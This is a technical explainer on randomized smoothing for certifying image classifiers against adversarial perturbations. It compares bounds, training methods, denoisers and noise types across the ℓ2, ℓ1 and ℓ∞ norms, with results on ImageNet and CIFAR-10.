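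For Gaussian steps, the shifts combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle: s = √(s₁² + s₂² + …). Lyu and colleagues deduce that steps with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on have the same certificate as a single step with

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …).

Two steps with σ = 1 are thus equivalent to one with σ = 0.71. Averaging two independent noisy copies of the picture would also reduce the noise to 0.71, so letting the second step depend on the outcome of the first does not reduce the radius. This rule is specific to Gaussian noise. For general trade-off curves, accurate composition theorems are difficult to find, according to *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025).

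Their classifier is designed to resist attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount. A first network takes a very noisy copy of the picture and produces a mask, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the picture by the mask and adds noise again. Masking reduces such an attacker's influence, so the second step needs less noise for the same guarantee. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and removes the rest, the noise's standard deviation falls by half. The gain does not extend to the ℓ2 norm, because an attacker could concentrate the whole perturbation on the remaining pixels.

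On ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 1.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary smoothing. On benchmarks they built from CIFAR-10 and a collection of face photographs, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by 1 to 15 points. The ImageNet gain is much smaller than the one the tight bound had already produced in 2019 with no change to the network.

### ImageNet results in 2019

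Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used residual network, on noisy ImageNet pictures to serve as the base classifier. The table gives the certified accuracy for each noise level and ℓ2 radius.

| σ | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

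The sudden zeros come from sampling. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of a picture receive the same label, the lower limit on pA is only 0.99993 and the certified radius is 3.81σ, so no classifier with σ = 0.50 can have a certified radius above 1.91. The summary table near the beginning of the paper lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.00, which labels 44% of unaltered pictures correctly, not 57%.

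These figures come from 500 test images, because certifying each one took 110 seconds. A figure like 49% therefore has a standard error of about two percentage points. Cohen and colleagues suspected that better-trained base classifiers could raise the figures.

To isolate the effect of the formula, they also applied all three bounds to one ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 and plotted the certified accuracies, which were highest under the tight bound. The formulas imply that, with 100,000 votes, the largest radius any picture can have is 0.14 under PixelDP's formula, 0.81 under the Rényi formula and 0.95 under the tight one. At a radius of 0.5, the tight bound certifies 49% of the pictures and PixelDP's formula certifies none. The Rényi formula certifies only pictures with pA of at least about 99.3% at that radius, compared with 97.7% for the tight bound (both taking pB as 1 − pA).

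This comparison is fairer than one between published results, because the PixelDP network with 40% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.2 differed from these classifiers in architecture, training, noise level and number of samples, as well as in the formula.

On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the convex method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues. A smoothed 110-layer network had higher certified accuracy at every radius than the largest model Wong and colleagues had released. When the base classifier used that model's small architecture, smoothing still certified higher accuracy at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the convex method's training, which its designers say drives many of the network's weights to zero. Smoothing does not restrict the base classifier in this way.

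The formula for R does not contain the number of pixels, but Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures can still have larger certified radii because they tolerate more noise. Suppose a classifier shrinks each picture by averaging blocks of two by two pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so a large picture can carry twice the noise of a small one and be equally noisy after shrinking. Its certified radius is then twice as large. Part of this gain is a matter of units, however, because enlarging a small picture and its perturbation by replacing each pixel with four copies also doubles the perturbation's ℓ2 length.

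### The reply from Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues accept that the 2019 bound is tighter, but they claim three contributions, one of which concerns attacks measured in other norms.

One of the paper's claims is that stability training improves both the certificates and the robustness, and that it generally works better than adding Gaussian noise to the training pictures, the only method that Cohen and colleagues used. The paper's evidence is a plot of certified accuracy in which the curve for a network without stability training lies well below the others. But the caption does not explain how that network was trained. If it was trained only on clean pictures, the plot shows that some form of noisy training helps, but does not compare the two forms.

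Even if the claim is right, it does not favour the Rényi bound, because any method that raises pA enlarges the radius under every formula. A defender could use stability training and then certify the network with the tight bound, which would give a radius about 20 to 25% larger than the Rényi bound gives for the same votes. The reply therefore shows only that the 2019 paper did not replace stability training.

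The other claim, that Cohen and colleagues discuss only the certified bound and do not test their classifier against real attacks, is incorrect as worded for the published version of the 2019 paper. In that version, they run a gradient attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, averaging each gradient over several draws of noise and using an objective from Li and colleagues. They search for adversarial examples beyond the certified radius to see how closely the certificate matches the real robustness of a deep network.

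However, they did not compare how smoothing and adversarial training perform under attack, but Li and colleagues did. Such a comparison cannot make a certificate more or less valid, but it is the only way to compare smoothing with the best uncertified defences, which have no certified accuracy. The reply is justified on this narrower point.

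## Does training on noisy inputs give a guarantee?

Training on noisy inputs gives no certificate unless the network also receives noise at prediction time. With that noise, the certificate is valid even if the network was trained without any. Cohen and colleagues point out that their theorem holds however the base classifier was trained, and Lecuyer and colleagues say the same of PixelDP. Training changes pA, the share of noisy copies that receive the top label, and how often that label is correct. The formula then converts pA into a radius.

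The formula gives a radius of zero when no noise is added at prediction time, because R is proportional to σ. Li and colleagues found their noise-trained network vulnerable in this setting, and they say they do not claim that their training alone makes a network robust.

Training a network without noise keeps its certificates valid but makes them nearly worthless. When Lecuyer and colleagues tried it, certified accuracy was close to zero. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results using PixelDP's bound for Laplace noise. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy is 55.7% for a network trained with noise and 10.6% for one trained without it. A classifier that labelled every picture "frog" would do about as well as the second network, because it would have pA = 1 and a valid certificate for every picture but be right only about one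 time in ten.

### Why an ordinary network fails on noisy pictures

Cohen and colleagues trace the failure to the geometry of high-dimensional noise. The Gaussian density is highest at the original picture x, but almost none of the noisy copies land near it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, each with its own noise, so the total amount of noise hardly varies between copies. At σ = 0.25, the copies lie about 13.9 from the original in ℓ2 distance, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

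At moderately large σ, the distributions of clean and noisy pictures therefore barely overlap. Ordinary training uses only clean pictures, so it does not determine how the network labels noisy ones.

The usual remedy is Gaussian data augmentation. At each training step, the program adds fresh noise to a picture and teaches the network to give the noisy copy the original label. PixelDP uses a single draw of noise per training step and averages over many draws only at prediction time. The same technique had failed as a defence on its own in 2017, when Zantedeschi and colleagues used it without noise at prediction time. Li and colleagues distinguish their method from that one because theirs also adds noise at prediction time. They add that robustness to random noise is much easier to achieve than robustness to deliberate attacks, so the theorem is useful because it lets a designer train for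 random noise and get a guarantee against attacks.

### What the training loss rewards

Noisy training ought to raise the probability that a noisy copy gets the right label. Cohen and colleagues give an argument that it approximately does. Let F(x) be the score, between 0 and 1, that the network gives the correct class of a training picture x. The defender would like to maximize the logarithm of the probability that the network labels x + z correctly, summed over the training pictures. A vote jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient, so they replace it with the score F, which varies smoothly. The goal becomes to maximize log E[F(x + z)]. Because the logarithm is a concave function, Jensen's inequality gives

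log E[F(x + z)] ≥ E[log F(x + z)].

The right-hand side is minus the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers, on noisy copies. Minimizing this loss therefore raises a lower bound on the goal. The right-hand side is also easier to estimate, since one draw of noise gives an unbiased estimate, whereas the logarithm of an average requires many draws.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 0.99 on nine noisy copies and 0.001 on a tenth. The average score is 0.89 and the correct class wins 90% of the votes, but the mean loss is 0.70. A network that gave the correct class 0.497 on every copy would have the same mean loss but win no votes. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training the network to maximize certified accuracy at a chosen radius might work better.

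They also tested whether the noise in training has to match the noise at prediction time. With σ fixed at 0.50 for prediction, certified accuracy was highest when the network was also trained at 0.50. Training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much.

In the stability training of Li and colleagues, the extra loss term is the cross-entropy between the network's outputs on x and on a noisy copy x′:

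total loss = ordinary loss + γ × [−Σ P(class j | x) log P(class j | x′)].

The sum runs over the classes, and γ sets the weight of the extra term. With augmentation, the target for a noisy copy is the true label, while in stability training it is the network's output for the clean picture. If that output is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", the extra term is smallest when the noisy copy gets the same percentages. The extra term doesn't require a label, but the network still learns the correct classes from the ordinary loss.

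Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier defence, has a similar extra term, but x′ is an adversarial example instead of a noisy copy. Later work showed that this defence did not make networks robust. Li and colleagues argue that their method avoids this failure because its robustness comes from the noise at prediction time, and stability training only improves the result.

Li and colleagues say their plots show that stability training generally works better than Gaussian augmentation, but in the caption they describe the much lower comparison curve only as "without stability training".

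### The price of noise

Even a network trained on noisy pictures loses accuracy as the noise grows, because the noise destroys detail. The table shows results for Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, each tested at the σ used to train it. The first accuracy column is for unaltered pictures, and the others give certified accuracy at the stated ℓ2 radius.

| σ | No attack | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
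|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

As σ rises from 0.12 to 1.00, accuracy on unaltered pictures falls from 83% to 47%, but the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify grows from 0.46 to 3.81.

At a radius of 1.0, the two noisiest classifiers both certify 22% of the pictures. Certifying a picture at this radius requires about 97.7% of its noisy copies to get the same label at σ = 0.50, but only 84.1% at σ = 1.00, where each copy is much harder to recognise. At a radius of 1.5, the σ = 0.50 classifier certifies 8% and the σ = 1.00 classifier certifies 14%, which is only slightly better than the 10% that always answering "frog" would achieve at any radius. The same percentages would be much more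 impressive on ImageNet, where a constant answer is right about 0.1% of the time.

The defender has to choose σ before training, so each classifier's results are limited to a single row. Published comparisons often list the best result at each radius across all noise levels, but no single classifier achieves all of those results.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Later in 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues considerably raised certified accuracy in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* without changing the theorem, the noise or the network architectures. They combined noisy training with adversarial training, using adversarial examples that targeted the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier.

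At each training step, their program searches for a perturbed picture x′, within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the training picture, that maximizes

−log E[F(x′ + z)].

The method estimates the average using one to eight draws of noise and follows the gradient for several steps. It then adds the same draws to x′ and trains the network to label these noisy adversarial images correctly.

Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar attack that maximizes the average loss, E[−log F(x′ + z)], but it did not work well. This expression and the objective of Salman and colleagues are the two sides of the Jensen inequality, with the signs reversed. An attacker can raise the average loss by making the network give the correct class a very low score on a few noisy copies. In the earlier example, one such copy in ten raised the loss to 0.70 while the correct class kept 90% of the votes. To change the smoothed label,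 the attacker has to lower the average score of the correct class, and maximizing the objective of Salman and colleagues does this directly.

On ImageNet, their method raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at 3.0. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. Extra data helped only at small radii. Pre-training the network and using unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 81% at 0.25 but did not improve it at 1.0.

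Adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust, and Salman and colleagues stress that this is true of their version too. The guarantee comes entirely from the certification step, which they took unchanged from Cohen and colleagues. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier protects a network that runs without noise, but it gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than their method. This is because it trains the network against attacks on clean images, while the certificate depends on how the network labels noisy ones.

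MACER, a 2020 method by Zhai and colleagues, follows the suggestion of Cohen and colleagues and trains the network to maximize the certified radius itself. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that MACER certifies 59% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 38% at 1.0, close to the results of Salman and colleagues without extra data.

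### Denoisers in front of a fixed classifier

All these methods require training the classifier on noisy pictures, which takes a lot of computation for a large network and is impossible for someone who can only query it. In 2020, Salman and co-authors proposed denoised smoothing, which leaves the classifier f unchanged and puts a second network in front of it, a denoiser D that turns each noisy copy into an estimate of the clean picture. The smoothed classifier returns the class c for which P(f(D(x + z)) = c) is largest. This method needs no new proof, because the theorem holds for every base classifier, including the combination of D and f.

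D can be trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the clean picture, or with a stability loss, which compares the classifier's outputs on the denoised and clean pictures. The stability loss worked better. A denoised picture may look slightly wrong and still be useful, as long as the classifier recognises it.

PixelDP's auto-encoder was an early version of this design. Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small auto-encoder with three convolutional layers in its encoder and added the noise after the first, so they had to control that layer's sensitivity. They then froze the auto-encoder and fine-tuned Inception-v3 on its output for 20,000 steps. Denoised smoothing instead adds the noise to the pixels, where the sensitivity is known, and trains the denoiser to suit a frozen classifier.

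At first, keeping the classifier fixed lowered certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues list certified accuracies of 56% at radius 0.25 and 19% at radius 1.0 for denoised smoothing, compared with 61% and 22% for the noise-trained classifiers of Cohen and colleagues.

Much better denoisers came from image generation. A diffusion model creates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, so it is trained to estimate the noise in pictures at every noise level. Carlini and colleagues, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), used such a model as the denoiser without further training.

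The model expects an input of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · n, where n is standard Gaussian noise and a is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise grows. A noisy copy for smoothing has the form x + σn. Multiplying it by √a gives the expected form if

σ = √((1 − a)/a), or equivalently a = 1/(1 + σ²).

When σ is 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, a is 0.8. The program multiplies the noisy copy by √0.8 and gives the model the noise level. It then subtracts the model's whole estimate of the noise in one step. Generating a new picture takes many steps, but using many steps here would be slow and would let errors accumulate.

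For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier that labels 88.6% of clean pictures correctly. They reported the highest certified accuracy at the time in the ℓ2 norm on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

The denoised picture is still not quite a clean one. If n̂ is the model's estimate of the noise, the denoised picture equals

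x + σ(n − n̂),

so any error in the estimate reaches the classifier multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the distance between clean and denoised versions of 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that it grew steadily with σ. A classifier trained only on clean pictures again receives inputs unlike those it learned from, though the difference is much smaller than with raw noise.

Carlini and colleagues had noticed the problem and fine-tuned the classifier on denoised pictures, which brought the method close to PixelDP's original arrangement. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further by drawing random noise, changing it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and training the classifier on the result. A single step of this attack was enough in most of their experiments. Salman and colleagues' 2019 attack instead alters the picture and leaves the noise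 random.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at six ℓ2 radii, using the best noise level for each radius. The last three rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% | 26% | 20% |
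| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| The same, fine-tuned on the worst noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

The unchanged classifier does better than the adversarially trained one up to a radius of 2.0 but worse beyond that, where larger errors in the noise estimate would be most harmful.

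The table does not isolate the effect of training, because the first two rows use a ResNet-50 while the others use the 552-million-parameter denoiser followed by a newer classifier with 87 million parameters. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each of their figures has a standard error of four to five percentage points. Their gains over ordinary fine-tuning range from one to seven points and are uncertain at any single radius.

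On CIFAR-10, their claim to the best results holds at the larger radii. They certify 54.6% at a radius of 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0, compared with the 52% and 40% that Salman and colleagues had reached with extra data. At 0.25, however, Salman and colleagues' 2019 method is well ahead, with 81% against 69.6%.

Better networks lose less accuracy to noise, but they still lose some. Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labels 79% of unaltered pictures correctly at σ = 0.5 and 68% at σ = 1.0, compared with 57% and 44% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier.

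A large denoiser also slows certification because every noisy copy must pass through it, and Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per ImageNet image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* instead guides the diffusion model with several noisy views of the same image and uses differential privacy to account for them together. On 250 ImageNet images, its results were mixed relative to the single-step method.

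Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, argue that large classifiers do not need a denoiser. They freeze nearly all of a classifier's weights and train a small number of added parameters on noisy pictures, which is Gaussian augmentation without training the whole network. At every noise level they tested, this made large vision models more accurate on noisy pictures than a convolutional denoiser did. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy comparable to that of a diffusion denoiser, while training about a thousandth as many parameters.

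## What can noise certify when the attack is not measured in the ℓ2 norm?

Noise can certify robustness in other norms, but it works better for some than for others. For ℓ1, the early proofs with Laplace noise gave nearly the largest possible radius. For ℓ∞, the usual measure of faint changes spread over a whole picture, the certified radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows, and no symmetric additive noise fully avoids this.

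### Laplace noise and the ℓ1 norm

Shifting Laplace noise of scale λ by v changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(‖v‖₁/λ). PixelDP's guarantee therefore holds with δ = 0 and ε = ‖v‖₁/λ, and the robustness condition becomes pA > e^(2‖v‖₁/λ) pB. Solving for the size of the perturbation gives

‖v‖₁ < (λ/2) ln(pA/pB).

Lecuyer and colleagues do not write this formula out, but their search for the largest certified attack computes it. Li and colleagues obtain a different radius by letting the order α of the Rényi divergence go to infinity. The divergence between the two noise distributions then becomes ‖v‖₁/λ, and their lemma gives −ln(1 − pA + pB) as the divergence an attacker needs. The label is safe if

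‖v‖₁ ≤ −λ ln(1 − pA + pB).

For pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, PixelDP certifies a radius of 0.69λ, about three quarters of the 0.92λ that Li and colleagues certify. For the same pA and pB, PixelDP's Gaussian formula gave just over a quarter of the tight ℓ2 radius.

With two classes, the larger radius follows from bounding the losing class's share alone. That share is 1 − pA around x, and the shift can multiply it by at most e^(‖v‖₁/λ). It cannot reach one half until ‖v‖₁ = −λ ln(2(1 − pA)), which is the radius of Li and colleagues when pB = 1 − pA. PixelDP's proof separately bounds the fall in the winning class's share and the rise in the losing class's share, and assumes the worst for both. In the example, the two bounds meet at 0.69λ, where each class would have a share of 0.4. Two classes' shares must add up to 1, so this cannot happen, and PixelDP's radius is smaller than necessary.

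A base classifier that looks at only one pixel value shows that this radius is tight. Suppose it returns the losing class whenever that value exceeds its original level by more than t. Laplace noise exceeds t with probability ½e^(−t/λ), so the losing class gets a share of 1 − pA if t = −λ ln(2(1 − pA)). An attacker who raises the value by t produces a tie. Li and colleagues credit Teng and colleagues with the proof of tightness. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the same radius by minimizing the top class's average score over all scoring functions.

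With more than two classes, PixelDP's radius can be larger. If pA = 0.5 and no other class has more than 0.01, PixelDP certifies 1.96λ and the Rényi formula only 0.67λ. In the limit, the Rényi formula restricts how fast a class can gain probability but not how fast it can lose it, so it allows the top class's probability to collapse in a way that Laplace noise cannot cause. Both proofs are valid, so a defender can use whichever radius is larger. PixelDP's can be larger only if the defender estimates pB separately, because setting pB to 1 − pA, as Cohen and colleagues do in practice, always makes the Rényi radius at least as large.

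The better formula also helps on real networks, though not at every radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with Laplace noise. At an ℓ1 radius of 1.0, the bound of Teng and colleagues certifies 38.8% of the images and PixelDP's bound 33.2%. At 2.0, their bound certifies 16.3%, slightly less than PixelDP's 17.0%.

### Other noise for the same norm

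Laplace noise is not always the best choice for ℓ1. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) analyses uniform noise, which moves each pixel value by a random amount between −γ and γ. The noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2γ, and those of x + v fill a cube of the same size shifted by v. In the worst case, the base classifier returns the winning class throughout the part of the first cube outside the second. The attack removes that part from the vote, so the winner keeps its majority as long as the removed fraction of the cube is less than pA − ½.

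The two cubes share a fraction of their volume equal to the product of (1 − |vᵢ|/2γ) over all pixel values. For a given ℓ1 norm, this product is smallest when the whole change is in a single pixel value, and the fraction they do not share is then ‖v‖₁/2γ. The certified ℓ1 radius is therefore γ(2pA − 1).

The table compares the two-class ℓ1 radii for three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian column repeats the tight ℓ2 radius because no perturbation is longer in ℓ2 than in ℓ1, and a change to a single pixel value has the same length in both norms.

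| pA | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 4.39 | 3.09 | 1.73 |

Uniform noise is best when the network is moderately confident, and Laplace noise when it is nearly certain. Lee and colleagues called the uniform certificate "inadequate" because it can never exceed γ, but a defender can raise that limit by widening the cube, as long as the network still recognises the pictures. According to *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021), Yang and colleagues later justified uniform noise theoretically as the optimal additive noise for ℓ1, and used it to set the record for ℓ1 certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows that "optimal" cannot mean that uniform noise gives the largest radius at every pA for a given standard deviation.

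*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* then improved on these results by giving up additive noise. It computes the average scores exactly instead of sampling them, so its certificates have no failure probability. It can also certify inputs for which the top class wins half the votes or fewer, which is impossible when certifying from pA alone.

PixelDP could also use either Laplace or Gaussian noise against ℓ1 attacks, and Lecuyer and colleagues compared the two after the first convolution of their CIFAR-10 network. At L = 0.1, Laplace noise certified 73% of the images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.19, compared with 65.4% for Gaussian noise. At L = 0.3, Gaussian noise was ahead by about 1.5 percentage points throughout.

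### Does the tight proof need isotropic noise?

In their reply to the 2019 paper, Li and colleagues say its analysis is difficult to extend to other norms because it requires isotropy, meaning that the noise looks the same in every direction. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point. The half-space formula depends on isotropy, but the Neyman–Pearson argument behind it works for any noise, as Lee and colleagues showed within months.

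Their method takes an original picture and one altered version, and groups noisy pictures by the ratio of their probability under noise around the original to their probability under noise around the altered version. It assigns the winning class to the groups with the highest ratios until their total probability around the original reaches pA. The total probability of these groups around the altered picture is then the lowest possible probability of the winning class there. Certifying a radius also requires finding the worst alteration of a given size. This is easy for Gaussian noise because it is isotropic, so every perturbation of the same ℓ2 length is equally harmful. Other noise can have a different symmetry that also makes the search easier.

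Lee and colleagues used such a symmetry to certify against attackers who may change a few pixel values by any amount. Their noise keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 255 levels at random. Under this noise, any two attacks that change the same number of values are equally harmful.

Suppose the noise keeps a value 20% of the time, and an attacker changes one value in a picture from level 10 to level 200. In a noisy copy of the original picture, that value is 10 with probability 20% and 200 with probability about 0.3%. The attack swaps these two probabilities and changes no others. The winning label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 19.7 percentage points, so the label is safe if pA is above 69.7%.

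When an attack changes several values, the calculation requires counting how many noisy pictures have each density ratio. The probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Lee and colleagues used exact whole numbers. For ImageNet, the calculation took about four days for each noise setting and radius, but the result applies to every network and every picture of that size.

On ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 53.8% against a change to one value and 17.6% against changes to seven. Gaussian noise reached 37.2% and 13.8%. Its ℓ2 guarantee applies here because changing r values by at most 1 each moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at most √r. A colour pixel has three values, so an attacker who can change seven values can fully control only two pixels.

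The reply from Li and colleagues therefore describes a limit of one formula. Their ℓ1 radius can also be derived without their method, because the one-pixel classifier that proves it tight for two classes is the worst case under the Neyman–Pearson argument.

### Why ℓ∞ certificates are so small

PixelDP's noise formulas require a bound, in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, on how far an attack can move the input of the noise layer. If an attacker changes each of n pixel values by r, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of r but an ℓ2 norm of r√n. When the noise is added after a first layer W, the defender needs the largest ℓ2 length that W can produce from any perturbation with entries of at most 1 in absolute value. This is hard to compute exactly because the worst perturbation could be any of the 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Lecuyer and colleagues bounded this length by √n times the largest singular value of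 W, or by √m times the largest ℓ1 norm of any row, where m is the number of outputs. They acknowledge that these bounds are suboptimal.

The resulting certificates were far weaker than those of rival methods. Raghunathan and colleagues had certified 65% accuracy on MNIST against changes of 0.1 per pixel. To match this, a PixelDP network would need 65% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.8, but the one built for L = 0.3 maintained that accuracy only up to 0.39. PixelDP also did worse than the adversarially trained Madry model under actual ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, its accuracy was 69%, eight points below the Madry model's. At 0.06, its accuracy was zero and the Madry model's was 22%.

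The tight bound of 2019 gives larger ℓ2 radii, but converting them to a guarantee per value still means dividing by the square root of the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of only 0.0013 per value, or about a third of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so the original is the only such file within that distance. To cover a change of one level in every value, the ℓ2 radius must exceed 1.52, and the best ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues certifies less than 30% of pictures at that radius.

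For Gaussian noise, a better conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ would not help, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the set of perturbations one can rule out from pA and pB alone is exactly an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and the cube's corners lie outside the ℓ2 ball of radius R when the ℓ∞ radius exceeds R/√d.

### How much noise an ℓ∞ certificate needs

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Zheng and colleagues tested this for ℓ∞ by asking how much noise any such guarantee requires. They measured the noise by the expected size of its largest entry, and called a procedure robust if, for every order α, the Rényi divergence between its outputs for the original and altered images was at most αε. This definition implies the same ℓ2 radius as Theorem 2 of Li and colleagues.

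With additive noise, robustness to every perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of up to r provably requires noise of at least a constant times r√d/√ε, where d is the number of pixels. For ℓ2, the corresponding lower bound is a constant times r/√ε, which does not depend on d. The theorems assume that ε and the noise are no larger than some constant, and they do not give the values of the constants.

Gaussian noise comes within a factor of the ℓ∞ bound that grows like √(ln d), which is 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues found that noise designed for the ℓ∞ norm, with a density proportional to e^(−‖z‖∞/σ), does much worse, exceeding the bound by a factor of about √d. In their experiments, Gaussian noise certified roughly half of the images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0011 on ImageNet. For the ℓ∞ noise, the corresponding radii were only 0.00015 and 0.000007.

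The theorem does not cover uniform noise. Two shifted cubes never coincide completely, so some noisy copies of one picture are impossible for the other and the Rényi divergence is infinite. Uniform noise therefore never counts as robust under this definition, although it has perfectly good ℓ1 certificates. Its ℓ∞ certificate is still very small. If every value changes by r, the cubes share a fraction (1 − r/2γ)^d of their volume, which gives the radius that Lee and colleagues derive:

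r = 2γ(1 − (1.5 − pA)^(1/d)).

This radius shrinks roughly as 1/d, faster than the Gaussian radius, and is about 0.002 of a level on ImageNet for γ = 1 and pA = 0.99.

A short argument covers all symmetric additive noise, including uniform noise. Let σ be the root-mean-square size of the noise on each value. Suppose each of the d values has a random sign, and the attacker moves each value by r in the direction of its sign. Now take the difference between a noisy picture and x, multiply each value by its sign, and add up the results. For noise alone, the terms mostly cancel, and the sum has a typical size of σ√d. The attack adds r to every term, so it shifts the sum by rd.

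Consider a base classifier that returns "blue" when this sum is less than rd and "red" otherwise. Around x + v, the sum is rd plus a symmetric random quantity, so blue gets at most half the votes. Around x, red wins a vote only if the noise alone pushes the sum up to rd. By Chebyshev's inequality and symmetry, the probability of this, averaged over the random signs, is at most σ²/(2r²d). At least one choice of signs does as well as the average, so there is a classifier that votes blue with at least that much confidence around x and loses its majority at x + v. No certificate based on pA alone can therefore exceed

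r = σ / √(2d(1 − pA)).

At pA = 0.99, the limit on the radius is 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√d. A different noise distribution could therefore enlarge the certified radius about threefold at most, and the radius would still scale as 1/√d.

A common test for ℓ∞ robustness allows each value to change by up to 8 levels. To certify an ImageNet picture against such changes with pA = 0.99, Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 5.2, over five times the range from black to white. Any other symmetric noise would need a standard deviation of at least 1.7.

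The argument assumes that the noise has finite variance and the same distribution for every picture, and that the defender uses only the votes. It does not show that the smoothed classifier is fragile, because the worst-case base classifier in the argument may be nothing like a trained network. It also does not rule out a network that can recognise pictures under such heavy noise.

### Do larger pictures make up for it?

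Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures tolerate more noise, which bears on that last possibility. Enlarging a picture by copying its pixels can increase the certified ℓ2 radius in proportion to the picture's width. But √d grows at the same rate, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

In this ideal case, a higher resolution does not reduce ℓ∞ robustness. This is consistent with the theorems, which give the amount of noise a given radius requires, while the resolution argument concerns how much noise the network can tolerate. The √d factor would matter less if that tolerance grew at the same rate.

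An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the ℓ2 radius would have to be seven times as large to keep the same ℓ∞ radius. The published results suggest a smaller increase. Cohen and colleagues certify 22% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, and the same share of ImageNet pictures at a radius between 1.5 and 2.0. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius falls from about 4.6 levels to between 1.0 and 1.3. This comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten and its photographs are not enlarged copies of small ones.

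### Using more than the votes

*Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* enlarges ℓ1 certificates without changing the network or the noise. It uses the fact that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so a defender can reject any image with values outside this range.

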